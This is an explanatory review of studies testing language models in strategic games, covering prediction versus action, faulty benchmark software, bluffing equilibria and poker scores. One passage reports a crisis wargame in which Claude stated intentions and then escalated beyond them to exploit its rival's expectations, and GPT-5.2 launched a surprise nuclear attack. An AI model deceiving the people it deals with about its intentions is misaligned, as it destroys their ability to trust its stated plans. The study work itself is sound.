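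People who play the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly often take turns, so that each gets their favourite option half the time. Akata and colleagues wrote a program that alternates regardless of what the other player does. The best response is to alternate with it, which earns 10 and 7 points in turn, or 8.5 a round on average. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it matched the program in half the rounds and averaged 5 points a round.

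GPT-4 had recognised the pattern, because when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards. It was right from round 3 when they described the same game as one between two strangers. GPT-4 still didn't adapt its own moves to the pattern when they changed the letters, the currency, the story and the payoffs.

They then asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5, and the share of rounds in which it matched the program rose from 50% to 80%. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had originally failed to use its prediction when choosing a move, since the prompt gave it no new information.

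The method also worked with people. In an experiment, 195 participants each played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4, which used the prediction step with some of them and not with others. People coordinated more often and scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes when GPT-4 predicted first. They were also more likely to believe they were playing a human. Their scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't change, although joint cooperation rose slightly.

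Predicting the opponent's move first helped GPT-4 a lot but Llama 3 only a little. One plausible reason is that the right reply in the Battle of the Sexes is to copy the predicted move, which GPT-4 could easily do once it had stated the prediction. Llama 3 could not reliably work out the right reply even when it knew the move for certain.

GPT-4's results in the Prisoner's Dilemma show that a high score can hide the same inflexibility. Against a program that betrayed once and then cooperated for nine rounds, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and betrayed in the rest. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but GPT-4 earned 90 of a possible 95 points. Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated too and earned less, 80 of a possible 100 points. When the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating after a betrayal.

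Later models coordinate better, at least with each other. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of repeated games of the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o did so moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Two players can also coordinate perfectly by always choosing the same option, so these results don't show that Claude learned to take turns.

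### Reasoning models

Riemer and colleagues tested one model trained to reason at length, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Against an opponent who repeated one move at rock-paper-scissors, it lost 0.07 a round, slightly less than the table-based program. But only 64% of its predictions were right, and it would have lost 0.54 a round by following them. It played well without predicting well, the opposite of Llama 2. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling and ask whether training for reasoning damages prediction. A simpler explanation is that a player can learn that Paper keeps winning without working out that the opponent always plays Rock.

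The same model lost 0.91 a round against the reacting partner, close to random play. (For the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, Riemer and colleagues report a loss of 4.79 a round, which must be an error if the payoffs are as stated. The best play earns about 8 a round and the worst about 5, so the loss can't exceed about 3.)

A much stronger model does adapt to opponents who react. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, a non-reasoning DeepSeek model and 184 people play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. For the LLMs, the moves were labelled J, Q and Z. Each match lasted 40 rounds. GPT-5 outscored the people and the DeepSeek model against all three programs, and it was the only one of the three whose score rose as the programs reasoned further ahead. With each extra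 step of reasoning, DeepSeek's score fell by about 0.23 points a round and people's by about 0.03.

This is strong evidence that not every LLM shares the failures of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The comparison with people is less fair, because the human players had three seconds to choose each move, believed they were facing another person and met all three opponents in a row, while each run of GPT-5 faced a single opponent with no such time limit.

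It is also unclear whether GPT-5 won because it had worked out its opponent's level of reasoning. Sohail and colleagues fitted several models of thinking to the players' choices, and the one that best fit GPT-5 has a player reason about what the opponent expects. They used another of the models to estimate each player's belief about the opponent's level, and GPT-5's estimated beliefs were more accurate than people's. But these beliefs are inferred from the moves, and players who more often adapted to the right level did not score significantly higher.

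The study's other game is a reason for caution about predict-then-act prompting. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The player does best by working if the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. The employer was a program that tracked the player's choices over 150 rounds and accounted for how the player reacted to the program's choices.

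| | Points per round | Rounds in which it worked |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.56 | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 1% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.50 | 40% |

Asking for a prediction produced large gains for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were at chance level and Gemini's were significantly below it, so accurate prediction can't explain why those two models improved.

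Without the extra step, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked almost every time, which a learning opponent can easily punish. Responding to poor predictions at least made DeepSeek vary its choices. Much of the benefit may have come from being harder to predict, and groups that switched more often tended to earn more. With the extra step, Sohail and colleagues say the prediction was used to select the rational choice. If software made that selection, the result doesn't show whether the models would have acted on their predictions themselves.

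### How far the argument goes

Riemer and colleagues argue that theory-of-mind benchmarks mostly test whether a model can predict or explain behaviour. It is reasonable to assume that a person who can predict a partner will use the prediction when choosing what to do, but they argue that this assumption fails for language models. Because anyone who lets a model act in the world cares about what it does, they call benchmarks that test only prediction "broken".

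FANToM and ToMBench, as well as the false-belief stories, consist of questions. GTBench and γ-Bench score a model's actions but don't require it to predict what other players will do, so their scores don't show whether a bad move came from a wrong prediction or a poor response to the prediction.

The claim about consistency is well supported for older models, most strongly by GPT-4's results in the Battle of the Sexes. The rock-paper-scissors results are weaker evidence because a model could have produced its prediction merely by continuing the text, and because Llama 3 failed even when it had nothing to predict. Together, these results show that a model can predict an opponent's move and still fail to act on that prediction. They give little evidence of how often this happens in current models, and GPT-5's play suggests that it may now be much rarer in simple games. But GPT-5 wasn't asked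 for its predictions, so the study can't show whether its moves agreed with them.

Riemer and colleagues consider the objection that some users only want a prediction, such as a negotiator who asks what the other side is likely to accept. They reply that a recommendation would usually be useful even then. That is true, but the negotiator may have good reasons to decide personally, and an accurate forecast would then be valuable whether or not the model could have acted on it.

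Because a model's play can be inconsistent with its predictions, good predictions do not imply good play, but prediction scores still help to explain bad play. GPT-4 needed a reminder to use what it knew, whereas Llama 3 needed help reading payoffs, and regret alone could not have distinguished these problems. The main finding of Riemer and colleagues also depends on measuring both prediction and regret, which suggests that either measure is incomplete on its own.

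The two measures would differ even for a perfectly consistent player, because some mistaken predictions lower the player's payoff more than others. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a wrong prediction about the partner need not lower the payoff.

Another objection is that AI systems should aim for equilibrium instead of modelling their opponents. Riemer and colleagues grant that this would be right in a closed system of AI players that all play optimally, but reply that language models mostly deal with people, who do not play optimally. They also accept that people would not want to be exploited by a model that adapts to them too well, which they see as one more reason to measure how well models adapt.

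### Asking for beliefs during play

In a matrix game, there is little to infer about an opponent beyond their next move. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a word game in which players also have to consider what others know. Two teammates, Alice and Bob, share four secret keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice gets a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives one hint for the keyword each digit refers to, such as bass, Zeus and takeoff. Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, each guess the code, and then everyone sees it.

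Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she can gradually work them out because she learns after each turn which hints went with which digit. Alice's team loses if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and wins if neither happens within eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob can decode using the keywords but Eve can't decode using only the earlier hints.

Lupu and colleagues pause the game to ask about beliefs, using versions of two tests designed for children. The first gives Eve three prompts, each in a separate run:

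- One asks her to guess the keywords.
- Another reveals the keywords and asks what she thought they were before the reveal.
- The last reveals them and asks what a second eavesdropper, who hasn't seen them, would think they were.

A turn counts only if the model's initial guess was wrong. In the weak version, the model passes if it gives any answer other than the true keywords, which shows that it has set aside what it has since learned. In the strong version, it must repeat its initial guess.

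Most models did well on the weak version, and Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, did slightly better than the newer reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. No model scored above 10% on the strong version. Lupu and colleagues interpret this as poor self-consistency, but the strong version is much harder than the children's test it imitates. A child who sees a sweet box has one obvious guess about the contents, while a handful of hints fits many sets of four words. The prompts also run separately, so the model has to recall a guess it never made, and a second eavesdropper could reasonably guess something different.

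In the other test, Alice gives her hints and then predicts Eve's guess. Every model except Llama predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she actually did so about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only guess at random among the 24 possible codes. Stressing in the prompt that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference.

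This is the most convincing failure in the benchmark, and it combines both problems that Riemer and colleagues describe. The models misjudged what Eve could know. They also failed to act on their own predictions, because an Alice who expects Eve to decode her hints should choose different ones. Llama's advantage is harder to interpret. Llama did point out that Eve could only guess on the first turn, but it was also less accurate than the others at predicting her actual guesses. A model that often gets the code wrong will predict fewer interceptions even if it understands nothing about Eve.

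Lupu and colleagues also recorded ten games by human teams against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve, then replayed them with an LLM in Bob's place. The human teams had won 40% of their games. The win rate was 17% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Bob, 7% with DeepSeek-R1 and 3% with GPT-4o. The sample is very small, and the human Alices had chosen their hints for another person. Two simple programs that matched words by similarity never won as Bob in these games, though they did better than all the LLM teams tested when they played with each other. Evidently, teammates can coordinate well because they make the same associations, without either modelling a different kind of mind.

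*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a far less controlled test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini led fictional nuclear powers through 21 crisis games. On each turn, a model could announce its intentions and then do something else. It also assessed its rival and could remember earlier surprises. The models produced about 760,000 words of reasoning, which Payne searched for each model's assessment of its opponent.

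According to Payne, Claude's actions matched its stated intentions while the stakes were low but exceeded them once the conflict escalated. In one passage, Claude wrote that its rival probably expected "continued restraint" and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this. GPT-5.2 was usually passive in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned to exploit that passivity. Under a deadline, it could escalate suddenly. In one such game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it in a nuclear attack.

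Gemini's prediction was reasonable given GPT-5.2's past behavior, but it didn't account for how a deadline changes what a losing side can gain by waiting. Playing against an opponent that always chooses Rock can't expose this kind of mistake, because that opponent's past moves perfectly predict its future ones. But one error doesn't show how often Gemini predicted correctly, and the game has no known best strategy from which to calculate regret.

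The written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of what drove the choices. A model can give a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision, and the training data contain plenty of ready-made explanations for nuclear brinkmanship. Almost all the games involved battlefield nuclear weapons, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. These choices could reflect the models' judgement of their rivals, or just their idea of how such a story goes. Payne could test the first possibility by giving a model a rival that reliably backs down when offered a concession, and checking whether the model's predictions and then its choices change.

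## A four-game theory-of-mind benchmark and its published correction

Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun built a benchmark of four games to measure four parts of theory of mind separately, and published their results in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (2026). The results looked plausible and passed several statistical checks. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun later compared them with the raw transcripts, they found that their software had filled in many of the recorded moves itself. They had also miscalculated the equilibrium of one game. Their second version withdraws most of the original conclusions.

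### Four games and an auction

Each game calls for a different kind of reasoning about the other player:

- Strategic Claim is a bluffing game. Each player secretly draws a number, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. A good player has to consider what the opponent believes about their honesty.
- The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma lasts between 7 and 15 rounds, and the players don't know when it will end. They can exchange messages before each round, so they have to judge whether the other's promises are reliable.
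- In Say the Same Thing, two players start with different words. Each round, both pick a new word at the same moment, and they have 20 rounds to arrive at the same one. They need to find associations that the other player shares.
- In Text-Dixit, both players see six strange scenes, such as a clock melting over a park bench. A storyteller picks a clue of two to four words for one scene and predicts how confident the guesser will be. The storyteller has to estimate what the other player can work out.

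The Text-Dixit score is 100 × (1 − d²), where d is the gap between the predicted and reported confidence, expressed as a fraction. This is lenient, since a prediction off by 20 percentage points still scores 96.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun added a sealed-bid auction as a control. Each player draws a value between 0 and 100, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. They chose it as a strategic game that needs no theory of mind, reasoning that the best bid depends only on how the values are distributed. That is true only if the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy of bidding half their value. Against someone who always bids 10, a player with a value of 80 should bid just over 10, not 40. An auction in which the winner pays the loser's bid would be a better control, because bidding one's true value is then best whatever the other player does.

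The seven models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most are small and cheap, and none is a frontier model today. Every model played every other model and a copy of itself, for a total of 1,855 matches, and received a separate Elo rating for each of the four games.

This is how the main conclusions changed:

| First version | Second version |
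|---|---|
| Bluffing converges to the equilibrium rate of 0.340 | The equilibrium rate is 2/3 |
| Kimi K2 alone plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma strategically | 78% of its replies in that game were empty |
| Models that are good at taking another's perspective are bad at bluffing | The valid data can't settle the question |
| Equal ratings in Say the Same Thing show that the game is trivially easy | The scoring rule makes all ratings equal, whatever the models do |
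| Models fall into near-equilibrium, QRE-like and near-random groups | A fixed bluff rate predicts their choices at least as well |
| Models stop bluffing when the prompt drops the language of the game | One model bluffs as often as before, and the other far more |

### The equilibrium of the bluffing game

In each of the ten rounds of Strategic Claim, a player draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims that number or a higher one, up to 6. An honest claim earns its face value. An unchallenged bluff earns the claimed number plus 2, and a caught bluff loses 4. An opponent who challenges gains 4 for catching a bluff and loses 2 if the claim was honest.

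Suppose that a fraction p of the claims at some number are bluffs. Challenging such a claim earns on average

4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2

This is zero when p = 1/3. If bluffs are more common than that, the challenger should always challenge, and bluffing is no longer worthwhile. If they are rarer, the challenger should never challenge, and players with low numbers should bluff more. So in equilibrium one in three claims at each number is a bluff, and the overall bluff rate is also 1/3.

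Players with the lowest numbers have the most to gain from bluffing. If those who draw 1 or 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest, a third of all claims are bluffs, as required. The bluffers also have to spread their claims evenly over 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each of those numbers is then claimed honestly with probability 1/6 and as a bluff with probability 1/12, so a third of the claims of each number are bluffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun report bluff rates only for players who drew 3 or less. In equilibrium, those players bluff on two of the three numbers, so the rate on this measure is 2/3.

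It remains to check that nobody would want to switch. Suppose that the opponent challenges claims of 3, 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities of 2/9, 3/10, 4/11 and 5/12. A false claim of 6 then earns 8 × 7/12 − 4 × 5/12 = 3 on average, and the other three bluffs also earn 3. Players who drew 1 or 2 would earn less by being honest, and players who drew 3 or more can't gain by bluffing. (A player with a 1 could also claim 2. The opponent can make this unattractive by challenging a 2 as often as a 3.)

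The first version had a target of 0.340 for two reasons. Its stated rules gave the challenger 3 points for catching a bluff, which made the break-even share of bluffs 2/5, but the implemented game gave 4. Pechon-Elkins and Chun then assumed that a player who drew the number v would bluff with probability 2/(8 − v). For the three lowest numbers, this gives 2/7, 1/3 and 2/5, which average 0.340.

That formula doesn't follow from the break-even condition, and their appendix contained the evidence against it. When they checked the case in which every bluffer claims 6, half of those claims were bluffs, not two-fifths. They also noted that a player with a 1 could gain about 6.4 points by claiming 4, which their assumed opponent never challenged. That is a large regret when a round's payoff for a claim runs from −4 to 8, but they still treated 0.340 as an adequate approximation. Even under the stated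 rules, 0.340 was the wrong target. With a reward of 3, the overall bluff rate would have to be 2/5, or 4/5 among players who drew 3 or less.

The error reversed the meaning of the main result. The average bluff rate fell from 0.52 in the first two rounds to 0.35 in the last two, and appeared to converge on 0.340. The correct rate is 2/3, so the gap between the observed and correct rates doubled from 0.15 to 0.31.

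### Empty replies recorded as moves

A reasoning model's hidden working counts towards the maximum length of its reply. Pechon-Elkins and Chun set that maximum at 1,024 tokens. The Kimi developer guide recommends at least 16,000 for such models. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* recommends reserving at least 25,000 at first, and warns that a model can reach the limit before it produces any visible text.

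When a model returned an empty reply, the software entered a fixed move without reporting a problem. In Strategic Claim, it did so for 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves and for 86% of GPT-5-mini's. The substitute was evidently an honest claim, since Kimi K2's recorded bluff rate was 0.3%. In Say the Same Thing, more than 80% of the moves by Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were unusable. The software sometimes replaced them with the word "word", which became the second most common word that players were recorded as agreeing on.

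In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi K2's reasoning used up the tokens it needed to answer, and the benchmark counted its empty replies as betrayals. Its cooperation rate therefore appeared to fall from 77% to 5% over the course of a game, which Pechon-Elkins and Chun originally interpreted as well-timed betrayal. The apparent betrayals also gave Kimi K2 by far the highest λ in that game, which they tentatively credited to its step-by-step reasoning. The growing record of earlier rounds may have caused the decline, since *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a study of text generation, found that longer prompts lead to longer reasoning. The models that replied cooperated between 85% and 99.5% of the time.

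The choice of substitute move is arbitrary, but it determines how a model that gives no answer appears to play. *MINDGAMES* (2026) replaces invalid moves in its three-player Prisoner's Dilemma with cooperation, so the same missing answers would have made Kimi K2 look cooperative there.

The substitutes also helped create the apparent convergence in the bluffing game. In all recorded decisions by players who drew 3 or less, the seven models bluffed about 39% of the time, not far from the mistaken target of 34%. Without Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini, the other five bluffed about 55% of the time.

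GPT-5-mini may have bluffed much more often than was recorded. It bluffed in only 13% of its recorded decisions with a low number, but only about 14% of its recorded moves were its own, and the rest were substituted when it failed to answer. If all the substitutes were honest claims and it failed to answer about equally often with every number, it must have bluffed almost every time it answered with a low number.

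### Ratings and the supposed trade-off

Models that always answered were affected too, because their ratings depended on games against models that didn't. In Strategic Claim, each of the other five models had six rivals, and in its games against two of them it mostly faced the software's fixed move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates with a betrayer gets 0 while the betrayer gets 5, so the software's betrayals lowered the ratings of cooperative models. Kimi K2 had the highest rating in that game, 1886, and GPT-5-mini came second with 1566.

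The first version reported a trade-off between perspective-taking, as measured by Text-Dixit, and bluffing, with a correlation of −0.95 between the two sets of ratings. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that the correlation remained significant when they left out any one model, and concluded that no single model was responsible. But two largely silent models had the two highest ratings for Text-Dixit and the two lowest for bluffing, and leaving out one model at a time never removed both.

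Leaving out both models doesn't solve the problem either. Across the other five, the published Text-Dixit and bluffing ratings still have a correlation of about −0.95, but those ratings include games against the two dropped models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also ran out of tokens, has the highest Text-Dixit rating and the lowest bluffing rating of the five. Without it, only four models remain, too few to establish a correlation. The ratings have to be recalculated from valid games, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun found too few of them to tell whether the trade-off exists.

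The auction results provide little evidence that the games measure something beyond general strategic skill. The first version treated them as such evidence because their correlations with the three usable sets of theory-of-mind ratings were only between 0.09 and 0.14. With seven models, however, correlations of that size are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8.

The ratings in Say the Same Thing were equal for a simpler reason. Both players receive the same score, so every game is a draw and every rating stays at 1500 however well anyone plays. The original conclusion that the game is easy was still correct, but the evidence for it comes from the players' words, not the ratings. In the 264 games where every move was valid, the players found a common word 99.6% of the time, and they did so in the first round in 63% of games.

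### A fixed bluff rate as a rival explanation

Among the five models that answered reliably in Strategic Claim, bluff rates ranged from 0.109 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.732 for Claude Haiku. These large differences appear to be real, but it is harder to tell whether they come from strategic reasoning.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared several explanations by how well they predict whether a player with a 3 or less will bluff. The simplest is that each model bluffs at a fixed rate, regardless of its number or what the opponent has done. They estimated each model's rate from 70% of the games and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this with five different splits. They fitted and tested QRE's λ the same way. The equilibrium needs no fitting, since it predicts a bluff rate of 2/3 for every model.

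The table gives the average probability, in percent, that each explanation assigned to the model's actual choices. These are geometric averages calculated from the published likelihoods. A coin flip would score 50.

| | Bluff rate | Fixed rate | Equilibrium rate of 2/3 | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.732 | 54 | 54 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.711 | 54 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.630 | 52 | 53 | 50 |
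| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.291 | 55 | 41 | 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.109 | 70 | 36 | 50 |

QRE did no better than a coin flip for most models because the fitted λ was almost always zero. The equilibrium rate did as well as the fixed rate for Haiku and DeepSeek, and nearly as well for Gemini 2.5, but only because these models' bluff rates happen to be close to 2/3.

The equilibrium also requires players to always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3, but the models' choices matched this only 29% to 56% of the time. Haiku bluffed in 50% of rounds with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, almost the reverse of the equilibrium pattern. At the equilibrium challenge rates, being honest with a 1 earns 1 point and bluffing earns 3, so Haiku gave up 2 points in half of its rounds with a 1, the number with which bluffing is most valuable.

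A high bluff rate isn't a sign of cunning either, because players have many more false claims than honest ones to choose from. A player with a 1, for example, has five ways to bluff and one way to be honest. A player choosing legal claims at random would bluff 79% of the time with a number of 3 or less, more often than any of these models. The first version listed the rate for random play as 50%, which would make even a random player seem inclined to bluff.

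The fixed-rate explanation can't account for Haiku's different rates with different numbers, and it predicts the choices of four of the five models only slightly better than a coin flip would. A model's average rate could also result from some reasoning about the game. A more direct test would change the opponent halfway through a match, from one who never challenges to one who always does. A model with a fixed habit would keep bluffing at the same rate, while one that reasons about its opponent would stop.

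Pechon-Elkins and Chun think the same problem may affect the study by Jia and colleagues, in which different explanations fitted different LLMs best. They argue that such differences may reflect only different habits or software faults unless a study includes a fixed rate among the candidate explanations and marks which replies were valid. The warning is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that Jia and colleagues' data contain the same faults.

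### How the wording changes the bluffing

Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini with three prompts for Strategic Claim. The original prompt described the game in terms of claims and challenges, a formal one used "report" and "verification threshold", and a minimal one gave only the payoffs. Each model played ten games against itself with each prompt.

The first version reported that both models stopped bluffing entirely with the formal and minimal prompts. Pechon-Elkins and Chun concluded that a story about a game triggers strategic behaviour. They later traced the result to a bug in the analysis. After they fixed it, Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time with every prompt, while GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate rose from 8% with the original prompt to between 65% and 67% with the others.

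The sample is small, but these rates have a standard error of about 5 percentage points at most, so the change in GPT-4o-mini is far too large to be noise. The change also puts the model almost exactly at the equilibrium rate. A tester might have rated its bluffing as near-perfect using only the formal prompt, but far too honest using only the original. One possible reason is that training for honesty may discourage a model from making a false "claim" but not from choosing a number in a payoff table. But that wouldn't explain why Haiku was unaffected, or why the formal prompt, in which players still "report" a number, had the same effect as the minimal one.

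The names of the options can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated in nearly every Prisoner's Dilemma when the options were named Cooperate and Defect, even with different payoffs and a neutral description of the task. When the experimenters changed only the names, to Circle and Square, all four models began to mix the two options. High cooperation rates in this game may therefore be due in large part to the word "cooperate".

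### Checks that would have found the errors

The easiest check is to test, before running the whole study, whether each model can finish an answer. *Same question, different history* (2026), which compares models' answers to questions about history, recommends this after two reasoning models ran out of tokens. One of them, GLM-5.1, completed only about 23% of its answers. The researchers turned off its reasoning, which raised the figure to about 95%. In a benchmark of strategic reasoning, that would remove part of what the benchmark is supposed to measure, so raising the token limit is better. The problem is also easy to detect automatically, since OpenAI's system labels such a reply "incomplete" and gives the token limit as the reason.

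A tester can also enter a dummy player that never answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes τ-bench, a customer-service test that includes some impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. An agent that returned empty replies got credit on these requests because it took no action. It passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In Strategic Claim, a silent dummy would have produced almost the same record as Kimi K2, and testers could hardly have missed the similarity.

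Substitute moves are sometimes unavoidable because a game can't continue without a move, but it is important to record them. *GENSTRAT* plays a random legal move when a reply is unreadable and records the substitution. Seven of its twelve models never needed a substitute. *LocusRL* (2026), a study of models trained on competitive games, counts unreadable replies, retries and substitute moves separately, and stores the model's original proposal alongside the move played.

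Pechon-Elkins and Chun now leave substitutes out of their behavioural results. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, does the same and reports the share of illegal replies separately. Excluding substitutes is much better than treating them as choices, but the remaining moves may not be typical. A model is more likely to run out of tokens in positions that are hard for it, so leaving those positions out could make its play look better or more consistent than it is. *The Copy Ceiling*, in which 42 of 234 first attempts at question answering came back empty, similarly points out that a score based only on completed answers measures their quality but not how often a user would get one.

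None of these checks would have caught the wrong equilibrium. A tester can catch it by calculating each player's best response to the proposed strategies, which is far easier than solving the game from scratch. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had in effect done this when they found the possible gain of 6.4 points, but they did not treat it as a reason to reject the target. Zhu and colleagues recommend a related test for agent benchmarks, running a program that solves the tasks correctly to confirm that the scoring works.

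Zhu and colleagues also recommend investigating unusual results in a trial run. The first version contained several: a model that never bluffed, seven ratings of exactly 1500, and bluff rates of exactly zero for both models with both new prompts. The models' abilities could plausibly explain each one, which is probably why the faults went unnoticed. Reading a few transcripts would have revealed the empty replies. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have published all the transcripts and marked which moves are valid, so other researchers can repeat the analysis without the substitute moves.

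## Poker against a near-equilibrium opponent

Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to work out the equilibrium of their bluffing game themselves, and they got it wrong. In poker, a tester can instead use a strong program that plays close to equilibrium as the opponent and see how much each model loses to it. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, did this for 14 language models. Their opponent was GTO Wizard AI, which learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself. (GTO stands for "game-theory optimal", the poker player's term for equilibrium play.)

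### The game and its unit of score

The game is two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are then dealt face up, first three together, then a fourth, then a fifth. The players bet before the first shared cards and again after each of these three deals. "No-limit" means they can bet all their chips at any time. If neither player folds, the player who can make the better five-card hand wins the pot. The game is far too large for anyone to compute an exact equilibrium, as researchers can for the small card games in *GENSTRAT*.

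Before each hand, one player must put 50 chips into the pot (the small blind) and the other must put in 100 (the big blind). The players swap these roles every hand, and both start each hand with 20,000 chips. The score is the average number of big blinds won per hundred hands, or bb/100. At −16 bb/100, a model loses on average 1,600 chips every hundred hands, or 16 chips a hand.

As a baseline, a player who always folded lost 64.6 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI. Such a player would lose 50 chips in half the hands and 100 in the other half, or 75 bb/100, if GTO Wizard AI never folded first, but it sometimes does.

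Each model played 5,000 hands. It received a text description of the hand so far and replied with an action and a one- or two-sentence explanation. It had no calculator or other tools.

### How AIVAT removes much of the luck

GPT-5.4 finished its 5,000 hands ahead by 29 bb/100 in actual chips. Provost and colleagues nevertheless give it a score of −17.8, because they use a method called AIVAT to correct for luck. AIVAT requires the tester to know one player's strategy, in this case the program's, and makes three adjustments:

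- It replaces the program's actual cards with a weighted average over all the cards that the program could have held, given how it bet.
- It removes the luck of the deal. Suppose that the model's position will be worth an estimated 300 chips if the last card is a heart, which happens a quarter of the time, and −100 chips otherwise. The average is 0, so AIVAT deducts 300 chips if a heart comes and adds 100 if it doesn't.
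- It does the same for the program's random choices, such as whether it happened to bluff.

For GPT-5.4, the first adjustment reduces the result from 29.05 to 5.52. Subtracting another 9.59 for luck in the cards and 13.77 for luck in the program's choices gives a score of −17.84.

The estimated values can be wrong without biasing the score, because the deductions and additions cancel out on average. In the example, a quarter of 300 equals three quarters of 100, and the amounts would balance in the same way for any other pair of estimates once their average is subtracted from each. Better estimates just remove more noise. AIVAT can't correct for luck in the model's own random choices, because the tester doesn't know their probabilities.

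According to Provost and colleagues, the method cuts the standard deviation to about a third. Precision grows with the square root of the number of hands, so this gives about the same precision as playing ten times as many hands (3² = 9).

### The results

These are some of the luck-adjusted scores, with their standard errors:

| | bb/100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
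| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 ± 6.9 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 ± 7.6 |
| Always fold | −64.6 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 13.1 |
| Random actions | −284.9 ± 15.1 |

Every model lost, but OpenAI's models improved from −136.2 to −16.0 in less than three years. GPT-4 would have done much better by folding every hand, and Grok 4 and GPT-4o did about as well as that strategy would have. The top three models are too close to rank. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 a great deal, but the 5,000 hands with extra high reasoning cost $1,915.

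All the models are far below GTO Wizard AI, as Provost and colleagues say, but the best ones have reached a level that was the state of the art not long ago. Slumbot, a specialised program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, lost to GTO Wizard AI by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. The comparison is rough, because that match took place in 2022 and GTO Wizard AI may have changed since. Provost and colleagues also mention that strong professionals win around 5 bb/100, but presumably against other people, so the figure doesn't show how they would do against GTO Wizard AI.

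Some of the models' losses come from misreading the cards. In about 2% of its hands, GPT-5.3 mistook an unsuited hand for a suited one (two cards of the same suit), or the reverse. Provost and colleagues consider this a failure to track the state of the game. The notation may also contribute, because the benchmark writes the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades as Qd9s. If a model drops the "d", it gets Q9s, the usual shorthand for a suited queen and nine. In all five examples that Provost and colleagues publish, from GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the second card is a spade. A tester could check this explanation by writing out the cards in words.

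It can't explain every error. GPT-4 once misread shared cards that included three fives as five of a kind, which is impossible with a single deck.

### Newer models and expert rules

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested two newer models against the same program in April and May 2026. GPT-5.5 scored −13.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −17.0, and neither score was clearly different from GPT-5.3's. According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, no major language model has beaten the program.

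Li and colleagues also built a system to help the models. Ordinary software reads the cards and the betting, looks up advice written by experienced players for that situation, and narrows the options to a few reasonable actions. The language model then picks one.

| | Unaided | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
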